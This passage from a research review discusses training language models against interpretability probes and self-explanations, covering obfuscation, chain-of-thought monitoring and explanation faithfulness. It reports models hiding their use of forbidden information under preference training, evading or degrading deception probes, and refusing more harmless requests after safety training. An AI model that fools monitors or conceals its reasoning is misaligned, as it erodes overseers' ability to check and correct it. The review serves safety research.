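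Nanda thinks the outcome depends on whether the model can earn a high reward without defeating the probe. If it can't, the probe has to be extremely robust. If it can do so by behaving well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. The digit experiment fits this account, because the model could easily learn to classify the digit instead of using the square.

The way the probe's score enters training matters too. If developers add the score to the loss and differentiate it, the gradient shows directly how to change the activations to lower the score. Common reinforcement learning methods for language models instead use

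E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(text)],

where r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(text) is the probability that the model writes the text. The probe's score is part of r, a single number that makes a text more or less likely. No part of this formula tells the model to write the same text with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues proved this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026. Some pressure remains, because any text that scores well becomes more likely, whether or not it deserves its score.

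Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes an experiment that weakens the link further. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, to recognise false claims and to judge whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn them. They then used the probes' judgements to reward the model, but took the activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. Because the trained model's own activations played no part in the score, it could raise its reward only by writing different text.

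The full system, which also uses probes after training to prompt and select corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. About 10 points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Most of the rest came from corrections early in an answer, which prevented later mistakes.

Goodfire also tested whether the training had spoiled the probes, and found that they worked equally well on the trained model's activations. This is direct evidence that a tool can keep working after it is used in training, at least over the roughly 360 steps of this experiment. But the case was favourable, because a model can easily withdraw an uncertain claim. And since the model's own rate of false claims changed only modestly, its activations may not have changed much either.

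### Keeping some tools for testing

Both sides worry about losing the ability to check a model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using one set of tools in training and another in testing. Tools used during training must need little compute, whereas a developer can use slower, more thorough ones for a single test before release. The essay calls this and other solutions hypothetical. It also acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the tools can be of one another.

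Friedrich and colleagues' table shows why the choice of reserved method matters. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. If an auditor had reserved them for testing a network trained with the gradient penalty, the score would have been 0.0, the same as for the gradients used in training. Grad-CAM and LIME would at least have shown the auditor that something needed explaining.

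One reader of Nanda's essay objected that developers who train on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning, and those who also train on the reasoning can still check its internals, but once they train on the internals they have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that internals can be checked in many ways, and that training against one check needn't make the others unreliable. Nanda is more worried about developers repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains, because this pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe. A frozen probe puts pressure only on what it measures, so a new probe might still work afterwards.

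*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, published in April 2026, cautiously favours using some measures in training and keeping others for evaluation. The July review asks developers to check whether optimising the training measures makes the reserved ones worse, and whether both sets miss the same problems.

A reserved tool can also fail when the model isn't trained against it. In an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* that the review describes, a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and no probe affected its reward. Before this training, general-purpose deception probes scored about 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Afterwards they scored between 0.38 and 0.66, although a new probe trained on the same kind of task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty didn't increase this drift. Before researchers blame a probe's failure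 on such a penalty, they therefore need to compare the model with one trained without it.

Developers can also accidentally optimise against a tool they meant to reserve for evaluation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing this with its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It warns that there are many ways to optimise a property reserved for evaluation, and that the evaluation can then badly mislead people who rely on it.

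## Learners that describe their own behaviour

The same network produces both a chain of thought and the answer it explains. In most of the earlier cases, the explainer was a separate procedure or a second network, so engineers could keep either the explainer or the learner fixed while the other changed. When one network does both, training on the explanation also adjusts the weights that choose the action. If a robot's displayed explanations come to match its driving, the explanations may have improved, or the robot may have started to drive differently.

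### Simulatability and leakage

A practical way to judge such an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's output. Researchers call this *simulatability*. If a nurse predicts the delivery robot's route correctly on 60% of trips from the camera image alone, and on 85% after also reading the robot's explanation, the explanation has improved the nurse's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

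The robot could achieve the same by displaying "I am taking the ramp". In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this *leakage*, because the explanation gives away the output. (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath studied leaks of the true outcome, whatever the model predicted.) Hase, Zhang and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that people's own explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of common-sense questions, and 97% of the time on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For example, an explanation that overexertion tires runners out leaks the answer "exhaustion" but still gives a reason for it.

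Their score therefore controls for leakage instead of forbidding it. A language model plays the observer and makes three predictions in each case: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, the case counts as leaking. The score is

LAS = ½ · (G₀ + G₁), where Gₖ = (1/nₖ) · Σ [ c(x, e) − c(x) ].

G₀ contains the cases that don't leak, G₁ contains those that do, and nₖ is the number of cases in Gₖ. The term c(x, e) equals 1 if the observer is right given the input x and the explanation e, and c(x) equals 1 if it is right given the input alone.

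Suppose 900 of the robot's 1,000 explanations leak. Those 900 raise the nurse's accuracy from 75% to 95%, and the other 100 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 points, but the LAS score is only 5, because LAS weights the two groups equally and the explanations that don't give the route away mislead the nurse. The drawback of equal weighting is that on a dataset where 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

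Hase and colleagues also used the observer in training, as a partner in a game. The players were rewarded when the observer predicted the task model's output and penalised for explanations that merely restated it. This improved the score in some settings. The penalty can miss restatements because the leak test uses the explanation without the input. For example, "the turning nearest the window" reveals the robot's route only to someone who can see the junction, so it would count as a proper explanation.

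### Explaining a policy without access to its decision

One way to prevent simple restatement is to hide the decision from the explainer. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, did this with a language model that explains a separate policy, for example one that controls units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Training works as follows:

1. The explainer reads the events that led up to a decision, but not the decision, and writes its reasoning.
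2. Three other language models read the same events and the reasoning, and give each possible decision a score.
3. A reward model learns from the cases in which those scores favour the policy's actual decision. It is a generative network that turns random noise into plausible sets of scores, which is meant to smooth out the three models' errors.
4. Each sentence of the explanation earns a reward equal to the change it makes in the actual decision's score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the explainer.

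GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that played no part in these rewards, then tried to infer the decision from each explanation. In StarCraft it succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% when the explanations came from an explainer that had only imitated examples, and 64.0% when they came from one rewarded directly by the three models. On mathematics questions, 45 people each judged three samples. They inferred the decision with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for explanations from the better of two rival methods.

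The explainer could still leak its own guess at the decision. When Yang and colleagues masked every explicit statement of a decision, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points in StarCraft, 1.8 on professional exam questions and 3.6 on mathematics, so most explanations contained more than a stated decision. But unlike Hase and colleagues' score, these figures don't subtract the accuracy GPT-4o would have had without an explanation.

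A deeper problem is that the explainer has no access to the policy's network, so it infers what the policy probably did and then argues for it. In the paper's exam examples, the decision to be inferred is the correct answer, so a good explanation is just a good solution. It could persuade every reader and still have nothing in common with how another model reached that answer. In this respect the explainer resembles the decision trees fitted to the robot's trips, except that it produces prose. The arrangement is at least safe for the policy, because rewarding the explainer doesn't change it.

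### When the reward model can't tell how the model got its answer

That safety disappears when a language model explains itself. Developers commonly finish training a language model with *preference training*, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or a reward model standing in for them, would prefer. The reward model receives the prompt and the response, including any written reasoning, but no information about the computation that produced the answer.

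*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) describes two tests. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice algebra questions. The prompt included a "math book" of worked solutions, including one for the question being asked, and an instruction not to use them. In the second, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about two people, such as a client and a toolmaker, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To check whether the model obeyed, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

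The model was already using forbidden solutions before any preference training. Its accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the solution in the prompt than without it, but it acknowledged using the solution only 1.6 points more often. The reward model gave it no incentive to be more open, because once the prompt forbade the solutions, correct answers that acknowledged using them lost reward, while those that didn't mention them still scored highly.

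The researchers first let a reward model pick the best of 16 responses. On the algebra, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3% and admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. But the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points, so the reward model was mostly choosing better answers. The pronoun test gives stronger evidence. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.9% to 73.1%, and the part that depended on the profession grew from 7.9 to 23.1 points, while admissions rose by less than ten points.

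They then trained the model itself by sampling ten responses to each question and teaching it to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. They counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the answer that the forbidden information suggested, didn't mention that information, and the model answered differently without it. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful responses, both for the model's single most likely response and for the majority of 16 samples.

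| | Algebra, single | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.4 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Smaller reward model | 28.3 | 35.8 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Larger reward model | 24.8 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| Smaller, with disclaimers | 22.0 | 29.9 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Larger, with disclaimers | 25.6 | 34.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

Preference training clearly raised the figure in five of eight comparisons and left it about the same in three. (The rise from 24.4 to 24.8 is one question out of 254.) Nobody wanted the model to hide its sources, but the training favoured silence because silent responses scored higher. This is a case of gaming, and a more ordinary one than most because developers routinely use preference training.

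The disclaimers in the last two rows are Ferreira and colleagues' remedy. Before the reward model scores a response, the researchers rerun the prompt without the forbidden information. If the answer changes from the suggested one to another, they add a sentence to the response acknowledging that the model used the information, which the reward model can then penalise. The remedy, including a second version with a looser trigger, lowered the unfaithful share in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. On the algebra majority figures, however, every model trained with the remedy was still worse than the model before training. Developers also need to know in advance which information to remove.

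### Rewarding decisions that depend on the stated reasons

Another possible remedy is to reward the model when its reasoning affects its decision. Mendi and Bent tried this in *Why2Speak* (2026) with Qwen3-8B, an open language model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The model follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time.

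Asking the model for reasons changed its policy before any training. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. An engineer who turns on reasoning to inspect the original policy is therefore inspecting a different policy.

The reward was

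r = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep),

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. A control group of models trained on correctness alone.

Mendi and Bent afterwards used a stricter test to measure how much the model's decisions depended on its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the format, which pushes the model back towards speaking all the time. The difference of 12.6 percentage points estimates how much the decisions depend on the content of the first half. Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward and measured the same difference in each model.

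| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Reward for correctness and dependence | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The results varied between runs. In run 1, training for accuracy cut the dependence from 0.126 to 0.046, and the extra reward reversed part of that drop. With the same accuracy reward, the dependence ended at 0.110 in another run and below zero in a third. The averages for the two rewards differ by about 0.056, roughly the standard error of that difference, and Mendi and Bent conclude that the extra reward brought no measurable improvement. Three runs per reward are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

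They also suggest that the reward might fail because it compares full reasoning only with shortened reasoning, not with filler text. A model can therefore earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it contains. Neither reward clearly improved the decisions. The training method compares several attempts at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when every attempt makes the same mistake.

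### An agent that has to act on its own messages

Mendi and Bent rewarded the agent for relying on its own explanation and hoped it would learn to do so. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, instead put the agent in situations where its explanation was the only useful information it had.

The agent moves through five rooms in a simulated building. Four identical ducks have nonsense names, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the duck named in the current instruction. It learns a duck's name by entering its room and looking. The names usually stay in the same rooms from one trial to the next but are occasionally shuffled, so the agent has to remember where each one was. At every step it also produces a message about which name belongs to which room.

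Roy and colleagues distinguish two tests of such a message. It has *correlational* faithfulness if the agent tends to go where the message indicates. It has *causal* faithfulness if the agent goes somewhere else when the researchers replace the message with a different one. An ordinary decoder, a small network that produces the message from the agent's memory, can pass the first test but never the second, because the agent never receives the message. Feeding the message back in as an input barely helped, because the agent's memory already held the same information and the agent could ignore the message.

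Causal Self-Talk removes that alternative. During training, the method resets the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode and leaves it the current message:

m′ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀),

where m₀ is the early memory, zₜ is the message, xₜ₊₁ is the next observation and f is the agent's rule for updating its memory. The agent has in effect forgotten everything except a note to itself. In one version it then carries on and learns from the rewards it collects. In a second it learns to choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact, and in a third to rebuild the lost memory.

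When the messages were simple tables, all three versions made the agent far more likely to go to a room that the researchers had written into the message, while correlational faithfulness stayed about the same as for the decoders. When the messages were sentences, learning from rewards still worked best, copying the original actions worked moderately well, and rebuilding the memory either failed or disrupted the agent's learning. All versions achieved similar rewards on the task itself.

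Here the agent's behaviour has changed to fit the explanation, in that the agent now uses a message it used to ignore. The words keep their ordinary meaning because the researchers also trained them to match the ducks' true positions. Without this training, the agent could have written its notes in a private code, as co-trained selectors do. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that truthful notes and high rewards went together in this task but may not in others.

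The causal test also has a limit. The researchers reset the agent's memory whenever they replaced a message, so they showed only that the agent can act on its message when it has nothing else to use. With its memory intact, the agent may still rely on that memory instead of the message.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

A more general method rewards agreement between explanation and behaviour directly. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ask a language model how it handles a certain kind of request and, in a separate conversation, give it such a request. A judge scores how well the explanation e fits the behaviour y. Call the score φ. Training then follows the gradient

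−E[ ( ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(e | q) ) · φ(e, y) ],

where x is the request and q is the question about how the model handles such requests. The first term changes the behaviour and the second changes the explanation. Developers can use either one alone, or mix them.

#### Moving the explanation

Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins, so that its descriptions of its own behaviour could be checked against an exact answer. Training included sample flips for every coin, but the probability of heads for only half of them. The model imitated the other 50 coins well but couldn't state their probabilities. The researchers then took 40 of those coins and rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. They scored its statements with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and negative for statements worse than a constant guess. R² rose from −0.23 to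 0.65 on the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins left out of this training. The score on those ten was about as high as for a model that had been told the true probabilities of the other 90.

They also tried the method on refusals, with Llama 3.1 8B. The model described in two or three sentences which requests of a certain type it would refuse. The same model was the judge, prompted to act as a jury whose members held different ethical views, on the theory that jurors would disagree about a vague rule. Another language model, Gemini, then used the description to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after training on explanations alone. It complied with almost all the requests that the description allowed.

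A second test measures how many of an observer's errors the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

This rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The original descriptions had made Gemini's predictions slightly worse than no description at all.

#### Moving the behaviour

Training only the behaviour made the model safer. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful response fell from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues call this a small shift, but users would surely notice it. Combining both kinds of training gave 3.5% harmful responses and raised predictability by 0.66.

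Whether such a change is an improvement depends on the rule. Suppose the robot's display reads "I take the ramp when the corridor is crowded", but the robot keeps to the corridor when the parcel is heavy. Training can make the display equally accurate by adding the words "and the parcel is light" or by sending the robot up the ramp with heavy parcels, which then slide off. Llama's stated rules were better than its conduct, so bringing the conduct into line did some good. This was also a clear case of shaping, because the text determined how the behaviour changed. It isn't gaming if the explanation becomes a better description, and most people would welcome developers publishing a rule and training a model to follow it.

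It is less clear that the descriptions improved. Behaviour training raised the jury's score, which was the training score, but the gain in Gemini's predictions, an independent measure, fell from −0.09 to −0.29. This would be expected if the model had learned to satisfy the jury. The other test with Gemini showed an improvement, with the model refusing 62% of the requests that its description ruled out, up from 36%. But a model rewarded for good behaviour without reference to any stated rule did slightly better, so the stated rules may have contributed little. Pres and colleagues' explanation is that this training leaves the descriptions vague, and different judges interpret a vague rule differently.

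Giving vague descriptions was also the easiest way for the model to cheat. In early attempts it often ended up reporting that it follows the principle "be safe" in every situation. The robot's equivalent would be "I choose the best route", which agrees with anything it does. A model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is also perfectly consistent. To keep the model away from such answers, the researchers needed structured questions, a penalty for needless refusals, limits on how much training could change the model, and the jury. They also needed requests on both sides of each rule. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its description of what it refuses went largely untested.

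Pres and colleagues also mention that the training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. They saw little loss of general ability in their tests, but discouraging such strategies could be a serious problem for a robot that steers by subtle patterns in how people walk.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A reward for consistency may not even be necessary. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on a fixed set of explanations and found that their explanations nevertheless kept up with changes in their behaviour. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A":

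1. The researchers recorded the model's answers with and without the hint.
2. From these they built explanations of the form "without the hint, the answer would change to B".
3. They trained the model to give these explanations, with a penalty that held its ordinary answers close to the original ones.
4. Its answers shifted somewhat all the same, so they worked out which explanations would be correct for the new behaviour, and compared the model's explanations with both the old set and the new.

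The explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old, although the model had trained only on the old. Where the old and new behaviour differed and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a test of whether the model judges people more kindly when they tell their own story, and 63% in a test of refusals. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better, which is drift inside a single network.

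Guo and colleagues think the effect requires that most of the explanations used in training match the model's current behaviour. When they replaced a share of the explanations with random errors at every step, the effect appeared if at least 70% were correct, but not at 60%. It also appeared when all the explanations came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's disagreements may have done less damage than random errors because they follow a pattern, but the researchers call their account incomplete.

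Perhaps the explanations stayed the same and the behaviour changed to match them. Guo and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by training a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed behaviour. It was right 78.5% of the time, exactly as often as the first model had been about the original behaviour, so the behaviour had not become easier to explain in general. It may still have drifted towards whatever this particular model tended to write about itself.

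A further experiment shows that, in at least one case, the explanations followed the behaviour. Alongside the usual explanations, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented things, without any explanations. The model then explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training could explain these answers only at chance level. Since separate training had fixed the answers, the explanations must have adapted to them. The explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers mixed in more realistic material, such as warm, sympathetic dialogues that make a model more inclined to agree with users. Developers could use such explanations to notice side effects of training without collecting new explanations each time.

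### Predicting behaviour and describing computation

The explanations of hints, refusals and coins are all predictions about outputs. "Without the hint, the answer would change" shows that the hint affects the answer, but not what the network does with it. Similarly, the coin model's report that a coin lands heads 70% of the time is enough for betting on the flips, but doesn't explain how the network produces them.

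To look for a closer connection inside the network, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question into another and measured how much each copy changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. The prompts for the answer and the explanation contain the same question, so some correlation would arise in any model that reads the question the same way each time. But the correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, whose explanations didn't keep up with its behaviour. The difference suggests that the successful model uses more of the same internal computation for answering and explaining, though its explanations still don't describe that computation.

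A prediction is enough for many purposes, but the difference matters when circumstances change in a way nobody thought to ask about. After training on questions about ordinary trips, the robot that detects people and the robot that detects the visiting-hours sign would both display "without the crowd, I would have taken the corridor". Both would be right, because the sign goes dark when the crowd leaves, and the hospital couldn't tell from the display which robot it had. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and it is still unknown whether practice with one kind carries over to another.
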